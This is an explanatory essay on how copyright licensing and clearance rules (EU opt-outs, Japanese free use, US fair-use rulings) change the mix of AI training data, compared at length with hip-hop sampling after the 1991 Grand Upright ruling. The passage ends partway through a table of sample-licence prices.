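# How licensing and clearance rules change what AI models are trained on

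## How permission rules decide what enters a training set

AI models that generate text, images or music learn from large collections of existing works, called training data. Copyright protects most of these works, including news articles, books, photographs, songs, software and ordinary web pages. Assembling training data requires copying them, and copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to make copies. Before training a model, a developer therefore has to determine whether it may use a work without permission.

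Film and music companies use the word "clearance" for getting an owner's permission to use a work. By extension, a clearance regime is the set of rules that decides which works a developer may use, with whose permission and at what price. Public debate about these rules has mostly been about money, particularly whether AI companies owe authors and artists a share of their earnings, but the rules also change the training data. If big publishers sign licences while the owners of small websites never hear about them, a model trained under those rules learns from a different selection of human writing than one trained without them.

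### From web crawl to corpus

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a corpus (a collection of works assembled for the purpose) that can contain trillions of words for a large language model. Most of those words come from the web and are gathered by crawlers, programs that fetch a page and then follow its links to fetch more. Before fetching pages from a site, a compliant crawler reads robots.txt, a file in which the site's owner states which pages crawlers may fetch. Many developers don't crawl the web themselves because the non-profit Common Crawl publishes a free, growing archive of billions of pages.

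Software strips menus, adverts and page code from raw web pages and keeps the running text. Filters then identify the language, remove pages that are very short or repetitive, and often score the rest with a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish text the developers prefer, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web text. These choices skew a corpus even before developers consider copyright. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, and found that its list of banned words disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

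The next step is to remove duplicates, because repeated text wastes computing time and a model is more likely to memorise it word for word. News agencies sell one story to hundreds of sites, and the same cookie notices appear on millions. Exact copies are easy to catch. The software computes a short fingerprint of each document and drops any document whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. To catch near-copies, it breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words, computes a compact signature from those runs, and treats two documents as duplicates when their signatures mostly agree.

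Finally, the developer mixes the web text with other sources. The dataset mix is the share of the corpus that comes from each kind of source. Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model gives an unusually full breakdown: 67 percent of the training text came from Common Crawl, 15 percent from C4, 4.5 percent each from books, Wikipedia and public computer code, and the rest from scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. The largest model was trained on the books more than twice and on the Common Crawl text about once, which reflects a judgement that books are worth more per word.

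Permission rules can act at any of these steps. A refusal in robots.txt can take effect during the crawl or long afterwards. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) describes how OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for Europe's official languages, went back through old crawl files and deleted sites whose robots.txt had turned crawlers away. For books, permission usually comes up at the mixing stage, when the developer buys copies, signs a licence or, as several lawsuits allege, downloads pirated copies. Because robots.txt applies to a web address rather than a work, an article from a newspaper that blocks crawlers can still go in if another site has reposted it.

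### Four clearance regimes

The simplest rule is free use, which lets a developer copy works without asking or paying. Japan has one of the broadest versions. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that since January 2019, Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act has let anyone use protected works for information analysis, including AI training, whether or not the purpose is commercial. Article 30-4 does not cover uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021 but requires lawful access to the work, so a paywall can still limit what developers copy there.

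Under an opt-out rule, such as the European Union's, a developer may use a work unless its owner objects. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text or other data. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and heritage institutions, and owners cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, but lets owners opt out, using machine-readable means for online works. The EU's AI Act confirms that both articles apply to AI training (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, 2025). A voluntary code of practice under the act commits signatories to obey robots.txt. It also asks those that run search engines to let sites refuse training and still appear in search results.

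Which exception applies matters less in practice than on paper. Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed people at eight European projects, most of them building open models with public money. PLLUM, a Polish consortium made up entirely of research institutions, could have relied on Article 3 but chose Article 4 because businesses were also meant to use the finished model. SOOFI, a German consortium, began under Article 3 and moved to Article 4 for much the same reason. OpenEuroLLM stayed with Article 3 and honours opt-outs anyway. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the interviews consistently suggest that cautious developers honour opt-outs even when the law may not require it. The limits of the exceptions are also unsettled. In November 2025, in a suit brought by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court ruled that the mining exceptions do not cover song lyrics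 that a model has memorised.

Under opt-in licensing, a developer may use a work only after its owner agrees. South Korea's Copyright Commission took this position in its December 2023 guidelines, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues. Developers can also adopt this rule voluntarily. GPT-NL, a Dutch project, excludes web crawls and trains on openly licensed text (text whose owners have released it for anyone to reuse) and text obtained through negotiated deals.

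Opt-in requires developers to find owners and agree terms with them, as well as pay any fee. PLLUM needed a dedicated team to approach publishers, and licensed text was still a small, though valuable, share of its data. GAMS, a Slovenian project, negotiated with the national library for two years over its in-copyright holdings before they reached an agreement in June 2026. For much of the web, it isn't clear whom to negotiate with. Cooper and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than one in a thousand items in LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion captioned images, had any licence information.

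Collective and statutory licences are meant to remove that cost. A collective licence covers many owners' works and is sold by a body that shares the money among them. Radio stations have long licensed music this way. A statutory licence is granted by law to everyone who pays a set fee, and the owner cannot refuse. The United States has had one for cover versions since 1909. Once a songwriter has allowed one recording of a song to be sold, anyone may record another version and pay the fixed rate.

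India is weighing something similar for AI. In December 2025 a committee convened by its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory blanket licence over every work to which a developer has lawful access. Owners could not withhold their works. Developers would pay royalties once they earned money from their systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and a new central body would collect and distribute the royalties. Nasscom, India's software industry association, dissented and asked for an exception for text and data mining with an opt-out, close to the European model.

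### The American rulings

The United States has no statute on AI training, and its courts are still deciding whether developers may use copyrighted work freely or need something closer to opt-in permission. Developers rely on fair use, which lets judges excuse some unlicensed copying after weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. The AI cases have depended mostly on purpose and market effect. Purpose favors the developer more when the use does something new with the work, which courts call transformative, while market effect weighs against a developer whose use takes the owner's customers.

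In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). He also held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, which gives developers a way to use books without the copyright owners' permission. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

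In the same courthouse that week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the use of their books to train Llama. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they offered no evidence of it. He made clear that he thought other plaintiffs could win, and wrote that these had "made the wrong arguments". Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in June 2026 the authors asked him for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already split over the question.

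The two judges agreed about training but disagreed about dilution, the theory that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books even if it copies none of their sentences. Alsup rejected the theory, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought it potentially decisive and faulted Alsup for dismissing it. Both rejected another claimed harm, the loss of licence fees that authors would have collected had the companies paid to train. That argument is circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one, and the court has to decide whether it does.

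An appeals court has since given licence fees more weight. Ross Intelligence, a now-defunct start-up, built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on the content of Westlaw, the dominant legal database. Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), and Ross bought training memos from a contractor instead. The contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. It drew many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for each point of law. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the federal trial court in Delaware, found that the memos reproduced 2,243 headnotes nearly word for word and that this was not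 fair use.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026, in the first American appellate decision on AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, and its advertisements compared the two products by name. The court also found that the market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing". The opinion is narrower than Mills (2026) takes it to be in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, which quotes that passage and concludes that fair use fails wherever such a market exists or is emerging. Ross's tool produced no new text, and Jahner (2026), in *First AI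 Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the ruling that headnotes are less creative than novels or journalism and that Ross competed with its source far more directly than a chatbot does.

Other courts could still adopt the reasoning on licensing. If they count a developing licensing market as something a copyright owner can lose, every deal an AI company signs strengthens the claim that its rivals must pay as well. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, makes a version of this argument in a brief in the largest pending case, citing agreements such as the one between The New York Times and Amazon as proof that the market exists.

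That case combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Authors Guild and The New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Record labels and screenwriters' unions supported the publishers, while library associations supported OpenAI. He had not ruled five days later, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In California, a judge hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic over song lyrics seemed open to fair use at one October hearing but called the company's arguments "slippery" at a later one,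 according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

As of December 2026, two US trial-court rulings on generative models favour developers, but they don't bind other judges. One appellate ruling, on a search tool, went against the developer, and it binds the federal courts of Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Training on pirated sources carries the clearest legal risk. For lawfully obtained text, the outcome depends heavily on where the owner sues and what evidence of lost sales they can bring.

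### The arithmetic of selective clearance

A simple formula describes what any of these regimes does to a corpus. Suppose that source k supplies a share sₖ of the corpus before clearance, and that the developer may lawfully use a fraction aₖ of it. The new share of source k is

s′ₖ = sₖaₖ / Σⱼ sⱼaⱼ

where the sum in the denominator runs over all sources. That sum is also the size of the new corpus relative to the old one.

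In a hypothetical corpus under an opt-in rule, small websites supply 60 percent of the text, large publishers 30 percent, and public-domain works 10 percent. The website owners have cleared 2 percent of their text, since most of them never receive a request. The publishers have licensed half of theirs. The public-domain works are no longer under copyright, so they need no clearance.

| Source | Old share | Fraction cleared | What remains of the old corpus | New share |
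|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sites | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Large publishers | 30% | 50% | 15.0% | 57.3% |
| Public-domain works | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 38.2% |
| Total | 100% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 100% |

The corpus shrinks to 26.2 percent of its original size. Small sites fall from well over half of it to less than a twentieth, while large publishers nearly double their share even though they add no text. A source gains share when its cleared fraction is above the average for the whole corpus, here 26.2 percent, and loses share when it is below. Only the ratios between the cleared fractions affect the mix. If every source cleared half as much as in the table, the cleared corpus would be half as large and the shares would stay the same.

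The default rule strongly affects the mix. Suppose the same three sources are used under opt-out instead of opt-in, half of the publishers' text is still available, and the owners of a tenth of the small-site text object. The other 90 percent of the small-site text stays in. The corpus keeps 79 percent of its size, with 68.4 percent of it from small sites, 19.0 percent from publishers and 12.7 percent from the third source. The small-site owners may hold the same opinions under both rules, but most of them say nothing, which opt-in counts as refusal and opt-out as consent. Under a statutory licence, or free use in its purest form, all the text is available and the mix does not change.

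A developer can offset this loss by repeating scarce text, as Meta did with books. In the opt-in example, it would have to show the model each cleared small-site page about 31 times to bring that source back to 60 percent. This repetition adds no new small-site writing and makes memorisation more likely. The formula also assumes that the cleared part of a source resembles the rest, which is probably false. Cooper and colleagues argue that data with a clear licence status is very likely not a random sample of the data developers could otherwise use. For example, a small site that has cleared its text may belong to a hobbyist who likes open licences or a business with a lawyer. Dividing sources into narrower categories helps where the data allow it.

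### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

The first effect of permission rules to look for is a change in the mix of material in a dataset, which leads to other changes. It can affect how closely the dataset matches the people, languages and kinds of work it is meant to represent. This depends on which text is lost as well as how much, since a corpus could remain representative after losing three quarters of its text but lose a whole language with only a tenth. Competition among developers may also change, because if clearance is expensive, perhaps only a few firms can afford a good corpus. Finally, the mix affects how the finished models behave, including what they know and whose style they write in.

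Dataset audits give the most direct evidence about the mix and representativeness of training data, because researchers can count which sites refuse crawlers and which works carry an open licence. Training experiments can measure what a model loses as a result, which these counts cannot, by comparing two models that differ only in their data. The cost usually keeps these models far smaller than commercial ones. Products built on licensed material are in commercial use, but they differ from their rivals in budget, design and purpose as well as data, so it is hard to attribute a weakness in one to its licences.

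Records of licensing deals show who has paid whom, but only for deals that companies announce. They are the best evidence of which owners are asked for licenses and which developers can pay, but they omit almost all refusals and failed negotiations. Economic models fill some of that gap by predicting how prices, entry and pay would respond to an untried rule, though their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about bargaining and costs.

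The longest-running evidence of how people respond to a clearance rule comes from music. Hip-hop producers built songs out of pieces of other people's recordings, and American courts began treating unlicensed samples as infringement in the early 1990s. The songs released in the three decades since show how producers responded. But a producer chose only a handful of recordings for a song, whereas an AI developer needs billions of documents.

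## What happened to hip-hop sampling after the court rulings

Hip-hop began with DJs who used two turntables to repeat the drum passages of funk, soul and disco records. From the mid-1980s, producers did the same with digital samplers, which store a piece of a recording, called a sample, and play it back in a loop or at another pitch. By the late 1980s, most hip-hop backing tracks consisted partly or entirely of samples, according to *All Samples Cleared!* (McLeish, 2020), a dissertation on the period.

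Few producers asked permission. *The Golden Age of Sampling* (McLeod and DiCola, 2016) describes how the group Boogie Down Productions built "Dope Beat" (1987) on AC/DC's "Back in Black" without asking the band, which later became known for refusing sample requests. The group's rapper, KRS-One, said years later that he still didn't know why AC/DC hadn't sued.

Other owners objected and then settled. Members of the disco group Chic got songwriting credit on "Rapper's Delight" (1979), an early hip-hop hit on which a live band replayed the groove of their "Good Times". De La Soul later settled with the Turtles, MC Hammer with Rick James, and Vanilla Ice with Queen and David Bowie. Music companies on both sides of these disputes were wary of a sweeping court decision. In practice, producers could sample almost freely, though they occasionally had to pay afterwards.

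### Two copyrights in one record

A recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and words, and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the recording, meaning the particular sounds on the record, and usually belongs to a record label. A producer who samples a record normally copies both the composition and the recording, and so needs permission from both owners.

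Congress gave recordings federal protection only in 1971, and on narrower terms than songs. The owner of a recording controls copies of its actual sounds, but anyone may imitate those sounds with other musicians. A producer can therefore have a band replay an old bass line or a singer perform an old chorus, which musicians call an interpolation. The producer needs permission for the composition but not for the recording, which usually costs more to license. The producer can't rely on the statutory licence for cover versions, because it does not let a performer change a song's basic melody or character.

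### Three rulings

The case that ended the informal arrangement was about "Alone Again", a 1991 song by the rapper Biz Markie. The song sampled four measures of Gilbert O'Sullivan's piano ballad "Alone Again (Naturally)", and Markie also sang O'Sullivan's refrain. Markie's side had written to O'Sullivan's brother, who handled the singer's American affairs, to ask for permission, but Warner Bros. released the record in August without waiting for an answer.

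Judge Kevin Duffy opened his 1991 decision in *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc.* with "Thou shalt not steal". He ordered a halt to sales and referred the defendants for criminal prosecution. The decision contains very little copyright analysis. In *Thou Shalt Not Steal* (1994), Falstrom complained that Duffy had created a harsh rule without reasoning or precedent, and proposed that Congress write a defence for samplers modelled on fair use.

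Duffy was a trial judge in New York, so his decision bound no other court. Record companies changed their practice anyway, because fighting a lawsuit cost much more than paying for a licence beforehand. Brandão Saúde (2020), in a master's thesis, collects examples. Some companies set up departments to clear samples. Others moved the risk onto artists, with contracts that let the label reject a record containing an unlicensed sample, end the deal and reclaim the advance. After a costly lawsuit, the label Tommy Boy gave De La Soul a list of artists they could not sample. Markie named his next album *All Samples Cleared!*, a title that McLeish and Brandão Saúde both borrowed. It has four samples, down from 12 on his previous album.

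Duffy had not explained how small a sample had to be to avoid infringement. Copyright law generally ignores trivial copying, under an exception called *de minimis*. In 2005, in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three other states, refused to apply the exception to recordings. The case concerned N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'" (1990), which contains two seconds of guitar from "Get Off Your Ass and Jam" by Funkadelic, George Clinton's band. The producers lowered the pitch, looped the fragment to 16 beats and used it in five places. A film company later put the song on a soundtrack, and the owners of the Funkadelic recording sued. They and related companies had filed almost 500 claims against about 800 defendants in one complaint, which the trial court split into 476 suits.

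The trial judge had found that no reasonable juror, even one who knew Clinton's music, would recognise the source without help. The appeals court accepted that this finding would settle a dispute over a composition, but held that a recording was different. Judge Ralph Guy wrote, "Get a license or do not sample." He relied on the wording of the statute, which lets people imitate a recording only when the new one consists "entirely" of other sounds. He also argued that a simple rule is easy to enforce and that nobody samples by accident. He did not expect the rule to hurt creativity much, because an artist can replay a riff in the studio, and he thought this option would keep labels from ever charging more for a sample than it would cost to re-create.

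That last argument holds only if a re-creation is a good substitute. A re-creation is less useful to a producer who wants the sound of a particular 1975 record, and, as Guy noted, it still needs permission from the owner of the composition. Cronin, a scholar of music copyright who published a commentary alongside the opinion, called the court's position "startlingly bold" and found no support for it in the history of the statute.

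Eleven years later, the Ninth Circuit disagreed with Guy's reasoning in *Bridgeport*. *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016) concerned a 0.23-second horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue", allegedly taken from the Salsoul Orchestra's "Love Break". The court held that a general audience would not recognise the snippet and that the *de minimis* exception applies to recordings as it does to other works.

As of 2026, the Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict between the Sixth and Ninth Circuits over very short samples, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* (2026). The Sixth Circuit covers Nashville and the Ninth covers Los Angeles, so a label that sells a song nationwide still has a reason to clear even a very short sample. Legal scholars still debate what should justify the exception for such samples. Johnson's *Beyond an "Average Audience"* (2024) draws on critical race scholarship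 to defend it.

### Fewer samples and the end of dense collage

Researchers who count samples have concentrated on the 1991 ruling because it came first and the labels reacted to it quickly. *How Copyright Affected the Musical Style and Critical Reception of Sample-Based Hip-Hop* (Sewell, 2014) compares music that five groups released before and after 1991: Salt-N-Pepa, Public Enemy, A Tribe Called Quest, the Beastie Boys and De La Soul. Sewell sorted every sample into one of three main types. Structural samples repeat through a track and form its groove. Surface samples, such as a horn blast or a James Brown grunt, sit on top of the groove or break into it. Lyric samples carry recognisable words.

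All five groups adapted to having fewer samples available. According to Brandão Saúde's account of the results, before 1991 they often built a groove from several records, with drums from one and guitar from another, but afterward they tended to loop a single record. They almost stopped using surface samples and used more lyric samples, mostly from other hip-hop records, whose makers had an unspoken understanding that they would not sue one another over words. Some of the groups sampled their own earlier tracks. Sewell disagreed with scholars who saw only damage in these changes, and argued that the outcomes for musicians were neither simply good nor simply bad.

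The five famous groups don't represent hip-hop as a whole, because all of them except Salt-N-Pepa were known for sampling more than their contemporaries and so had more room to cut back. McLeish (2023), in *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner*, repeated the analysis on about 50 songs a year from 1988 to 1993. She picked them from three Billboard charts (the Hot 100, the rap chart and the chart for Black or R&B singles) and included acts that histories of hip-hop usually leave out, such as MC Hammer and Vanilla Ice. To identify the samples, she started with WhoSampled, a website where users list which records a song borrows from, and added those that she and other listeners heard or found in liner notes. Fewer than ten samples remained untraced.

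She also counted differently from Sewell, who treated a groove assembled from several records as one sample. Tone Loc's "Funky Cold Medina" (1989) loops a Rolling Stones cowbell, Gap Band drums, a passage of Foreigner and a Kiss guitar part, which Sewell's method counts as one sample and McLeish's as four. Both still found that the average number of samples per song peaked in 1989 or 1990 and then dropped, to 2.5 in McLeish's corpus by 1993.

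The average doesn't show most of the change, which happened among the songs with the most samples. In 1988 the typical charting hip-hop song had two samples or fewer, while Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" had 23 and the next densest song had nine. Dense sampling spread over the next two years. Pop-rap acts such as Kid 'N Play released songs with ten samples, and in 1990 an Ice Cube song had 15 and N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'," later at issue in a Sixth Circuit case, had 17. The highest count in the corpus then fell to 14 in 1991 and 11 in 1992, and by 1993 the outliers were gone.

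Artists who used one or two samples per song kept doing so. DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince, the pop-rap duo that included Will Smith, used two samples on their 1988 hit "Parents Just Don't Understand" and one on "I'm Looking for the One" in 1993. Producers who built songs from many small samples came under pressure. Chuck D, Public Enemy's lead rapper, said that the group had layered "thousands of sounds", that defending against a claim cost too much, and that they had changed their whole style by 1991.

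Watson's *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music* (2024) reached much the same result with a different method. Watson built his own dataset of digital sampling and estimated how sampling changed when federal courts strengthened existing copyrights. Sampling fell significantly after the 1991 decision, almost entirely because songs contained fewer samples. The decision had little effect on whether a new song used any samples.

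Watson also found the largest change among the most prominent artists, who perhaps had the most to lose in court. Public Enemy fits this pattern, but McLeish's pop-rap stars were at least as famous and hardly changed. However, a large drop among a few well-known collage artists could dominate an average for prominent acts.

### What producers kept

Producers who had to use fewer samples cut some types more than others. In 1988 and 1989, structural and lyric samples each made up about 40 percent of the samples in McLeish's corpus. By 1993, structural samples had risen to 59 percent and lyric samples had fallen to around 30 percent. Surface samples, which peaked as a share in 1990, were down to 7.38 percent. With about 50 songs and 2.5 samples per song, the 1993 total is roughly 125 samples, of which only about nine were surface samples. Choosing a few different songs could have doubled or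 halved that share. The decline is still clear, because Sewell found that surface samples almost vanished from a separate set of records.

A licence for a one-beat horn blast buys much less music than a licence for a groove that runs through the whole song. McLeish thinks producers tried to get more value from each licence, and two other changes fit her explanation. The use of "intact" samples, which take the whole band instead of the drums or bass alone and are easier for listeners to recognise, jumped in 1993. Producers also turned to recurring lyric samples, because they could clear a phrase once and use it as a chorus. The producer Dr. Dre, for example, repeats George Clinton's words "the bomb" throughout Snoop Doggy Dogg's "Who Am I? (What's My Name?)" (1993).

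The same track contains only two samples but seven interpolations, including a hook that takes its melody and rhythm from Clinton's "Atomic Dog". The share of songs in McLeish's corpus with at least one interpolation rose gradually over the period and reached 60 percent by 1993. Producers who re-recorded a part needed only one of the two permissions. Some AI developers similarly use synthetic data, written by a model, in place of text they cannot clear. Dre's replayed parts also lacked the crackle and room sound that a sample brings from an old record, so a young listener who didn't know 1970s funk could take them for new music.

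Producers kept sampling, though. The share of songs with no samples was about 10 percent from 1989 to 1991 and fell in 1992. It should have jumped if the ruling had scared producers away from sampling altogether. Watson also found that songs were about as likely to contain a sample as before.

Watson found that producers also drew on a less diverse range of music after the decision. His result is the closest hip-hop equivalent to measuring the mix of sources in an AI training dataset. It cannot be inferred from the number of samples, because a producer could halve the samples in a song and still choose them from as many genres and decades as before.

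### How much of this the ruling caused

McLeish is confident that the ruling played an important part but does not claim that it acted alone. In her figures, sampling was already declining, with the average number of samples per song peaking a year or two before the case. Duffy ruled on 17 December 1991, so nearly all the songs that charted that year were already finished, and the most heavily sampled of them had 14 samples, down from 17 in 1990. McLeish points out that no song released after the ruling had more than 15 samples, but no 1991 song did either.

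One explanation is that legal pressure on sampling built gradually, and Duffy's decision then made it widespread. Copyright owners had been extracting settlements for years, and Chuck D has said that Public Enemy changed course before any judge had ruled. Another explanation is that tastes were already moving away from collage when the case arose.

Brandão Saúde tested for a break in sampling trends at the ruling and found none. She took one Billboard hip-hop and R&B chart from each quarter from 1990 to 1993 and looked up the top 50 songs on each in WhoSampled, which gave 800 chart entries, half from before the ruling and half from after. She then ran an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event, extends it past the event, and checks whether later observations depart from it. The average number of samples per chart rose from 48 to 63, though she had expected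 it to fall. The share of samples that were re-performed also rose, but neither change was statistically significant.

Her fitted trend lines allow a more direct comparison. Extended over the eight later charts, they predict almost exactly what she observed:

| Average per chart | Before the ruling | Forecast from the earlier trend | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 48.3 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
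| Share re-performed | 18.8% | 25.9% | 25.6% |

Brandão Saúde's result for re-recording, or interpolation, matters most here. Interpolation seems to have been growing at about the same pace before Duffy's ruling as after it, so its growth after 1991 does not by itself show that producers were responding to the ruling. The similar pace does not prove that they weren't responding, because the data covered only eight charts and the slopes were not significant. Brandão Saúde herself says there were too few points in time for meaningful conclusions.

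The rise in samples conflicts less with McLeish's results than it seems to. Brandão Saúde counted samples per chart, and the charts mix rap with R&B. The total can grow because more rap songs reach the chart, or because R&B producers take up sampling, even while each rap song uses fewer samples than before. She also found no information on samples for about 16 of every 50 songs before the ruling and about 11 afterwards. Among the songs with information, the average rises from 1.4 to 1.6 samples per song, roughly half the original increase. Her test is therefore weak evidence against a fall within hip-hop, but it is a good reason not to treat December 1991 as the date when everything changed.

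G-funk is the most serious rival explanation for the decline in sampling. This smooth style of West Coast gangsta rap, built on synthesisers and live instruments, came to dominate the charts after Dr. Dre released *The Chronic* in December 1992. Producers who copied it would have used fewer samples and more replayed parts even without the court rulings. Even Public Enemy followed the fashion with "I Stand Accused" (1994), which has a slow tempo, a smooth synthesiser and four samples, none of them surface samples. Dre liked re-recording partly because it gave him control over each instrument. He was already using G-funk's whining synthesiser sound in 1990, on Above the Law's "Murder Rap".

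However, G-funk probably wasn't the main cause of the decline in collage, because the densest songs had gone from 17 samples to 11 before *The Chronic* could have had much influence on the charts. Clearance rules probably also helped G-funk spread, since a producer who replayed a Parliament song avoided paying for the recording. G-funk then gave producers a reason besides clearance to avoid collage.

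Errors in the data could push the estimates in either direction. WhoSampled depends on people recognising a borrowed sound, and they are more likely to miss a fragment buried in a Public Enemy track than a loop that runs for four minutes. If they missed many fragments from the late 1980s, the real fall was steeper than the counts suggest. But after 1991 producers had good reason to disguise uncleared samples, and missing those would make the fall look too steep. McLeish also listened for samples herself, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Her corpus ends in 1993, two years after the ruling, and includes only songs that charted, so it can't be used to tell whether collage survived on records that sold too little to attract a lawsuit. Sewell's comparison covers about ten years, which makes it less likely that the fall was only a brief dip, but only for her five groups.

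All the studies of 1991 share one weakness. The ruling reached every American hip-hop producer at once, which leaves no untouched group for comparison. Didwania (2018), in *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation*, got around this by studying songs from the early twentieth century, whose copyrights ran out at different times. She used an online database of sampling to follow how often later musicians reused each song, year by year. In simplified form, her comparison is

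reuse of song i in year t ≈ aᵢ × bₜ × c

where aᵢ stands for how attractive song i is to borrowers in general, bₜ for how much borrowing goes on in year t, and c for the effect of copyright. The factor c applies only while the song is under copyright, and otherwise equals one. A popular song raises its own aᵢ, and a fashion for sampling raises bₜ for every song, so neither can pass for an effect of copyright.

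Didwania found that musicians used a protected song less than half as often as they would have if it had been in the public domain. An earlier version of the paper (Didwania, 2016), with data for 1923 to 2013, put this ratio, c, between 0.25 and 0.5. In that version, she also tested false copyright expiry dates two, five or ten years before or after the real ones. These produced no significant effect, which suggests that reuse changed when the copyright actually ended.

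Didwania's estimate can't be used to calculate how many samples the 1991 ruling removed. It compares protected songs with ones that are free to use, whereas Duffy's decision made owners and labels stricter about a right that already existed. Her comparison also uses old popular songs, while hip-hop producers mostly wanted funk and soul from the 1960s and 1970s. Her study does provide evidence, unaffected by changes in musical fashion, that musicians borrow much less when they need permission.

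The best supported change is the disappearance of dense collage from the charts. Sewell and McLeish both found it despite choosing their songs differently, it happened on both coasts, and it was well under way before G-funk could have caused it. The same evidence, along with Watson's separate dataset, supports a fall in samples per song. Legal pressure is the most plausible main cause of both changes, if it includes the settlements before 1991 as well as the ruling. The move towards longer, more recognisable loops is also credible, though the evidence comes from small yearly counts and from listeners, who find obvious samples more easily than hidden ones. Re-recording certainly grew, but producers had begun to favour it before the ruling, partly for musical reasons, and nobody has measured how much of the growth came from the cost of permission.

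## What sample clearance cost, and how far the comparison with AI goes

After 1991, a producer who wanted to put a sample on a commercial record usually had to make two deals. The record label that owned the recording typically asked for an up-front advance and a royalty on every copy sold. McPherson LLP (2014), a law firm, put the usual advance at $5,000 to $10,000 and the royalty at two to seven cents a copy, depending on how long the sample was and how much it mattered to the new song. The songwriter or publisher who owned the composition usually wanted part-ownership of the new song, and with it a share of the songwriting royalties.

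Either owner could refuse for any reason. *Care for a Sample?* (Corrado, 2019) gives the examples of the rock singer Steve Miller, who does not license his music for hip-hop, and an Australian musician who let Jay-Z use a sample only if the record contained no swearing. Owners usually wanted to hear the finished song before deciding, so the artist paid for studio time first and lost that money if an owner refused. An artist with one permission still needed the other, which let the second owner ask for more.

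The Verve, a British rock band, built "Bitter Sweet Symphony" (1997) around an orchestral recording of a Rolling Stones song. *A Compulsory License for Digital Music Sampling* (Metcalf, 2011) describes how the band licensed the recording and agreed to split the songwriting royalties equally with ABKCO, which owned the Stones' composition. When the song became a hit, ABKCO demanded all the royalties and threatened to have the record withdrawn, and the band gave in. Its singer complained that the band had added 47 tracks of music to a four-bar sample. He got the rights back in 2019, when Mick Jagger and Keith Richards gave them up.

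Because each owner set a price without regard to the others, the shares could add up to more than the whole song. If three publishers each want 40 percent of the songwriting income, the artist owes 120 percent and has to cover the extra 20 percent from other income. Economists call this royalty stacking. Artists could also have to license any samples within the song they sampled. According to *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* (Willey 2014), Jay-Z used less than two seconds of the rapper KRS-One's voice in "Takeover" (2001), but also had to license the samples in the rest of KRS-One's song, even though listeners couldn't hear them in "Takeover."

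### What two collage albums would have cost

In *Creative License*, McLeod and DiCola (2011) estimated what it would cost to release two of the densest sample-based albums legally. They interviewed more than 100 musicians, lawyers and managers, and drew up a price list with help from the music lawyer Whitney Broussard. The price depends on how well known the sampled song is and how heavily the new song uses it. Each cell below gives the price of the recording first, then the price of the composition. Percentages are shares of the new composition.

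| Profile of the sampled song | Small use | Moderate use | Extensive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to $500; nothing | $2,500 or 1¢ a copy; $4,000 or 10% | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% |
| Medium | $2,500 or 1¢ a copy; $4,000 or 10% | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% | $15,000 or 5¢ a copy; 40% |
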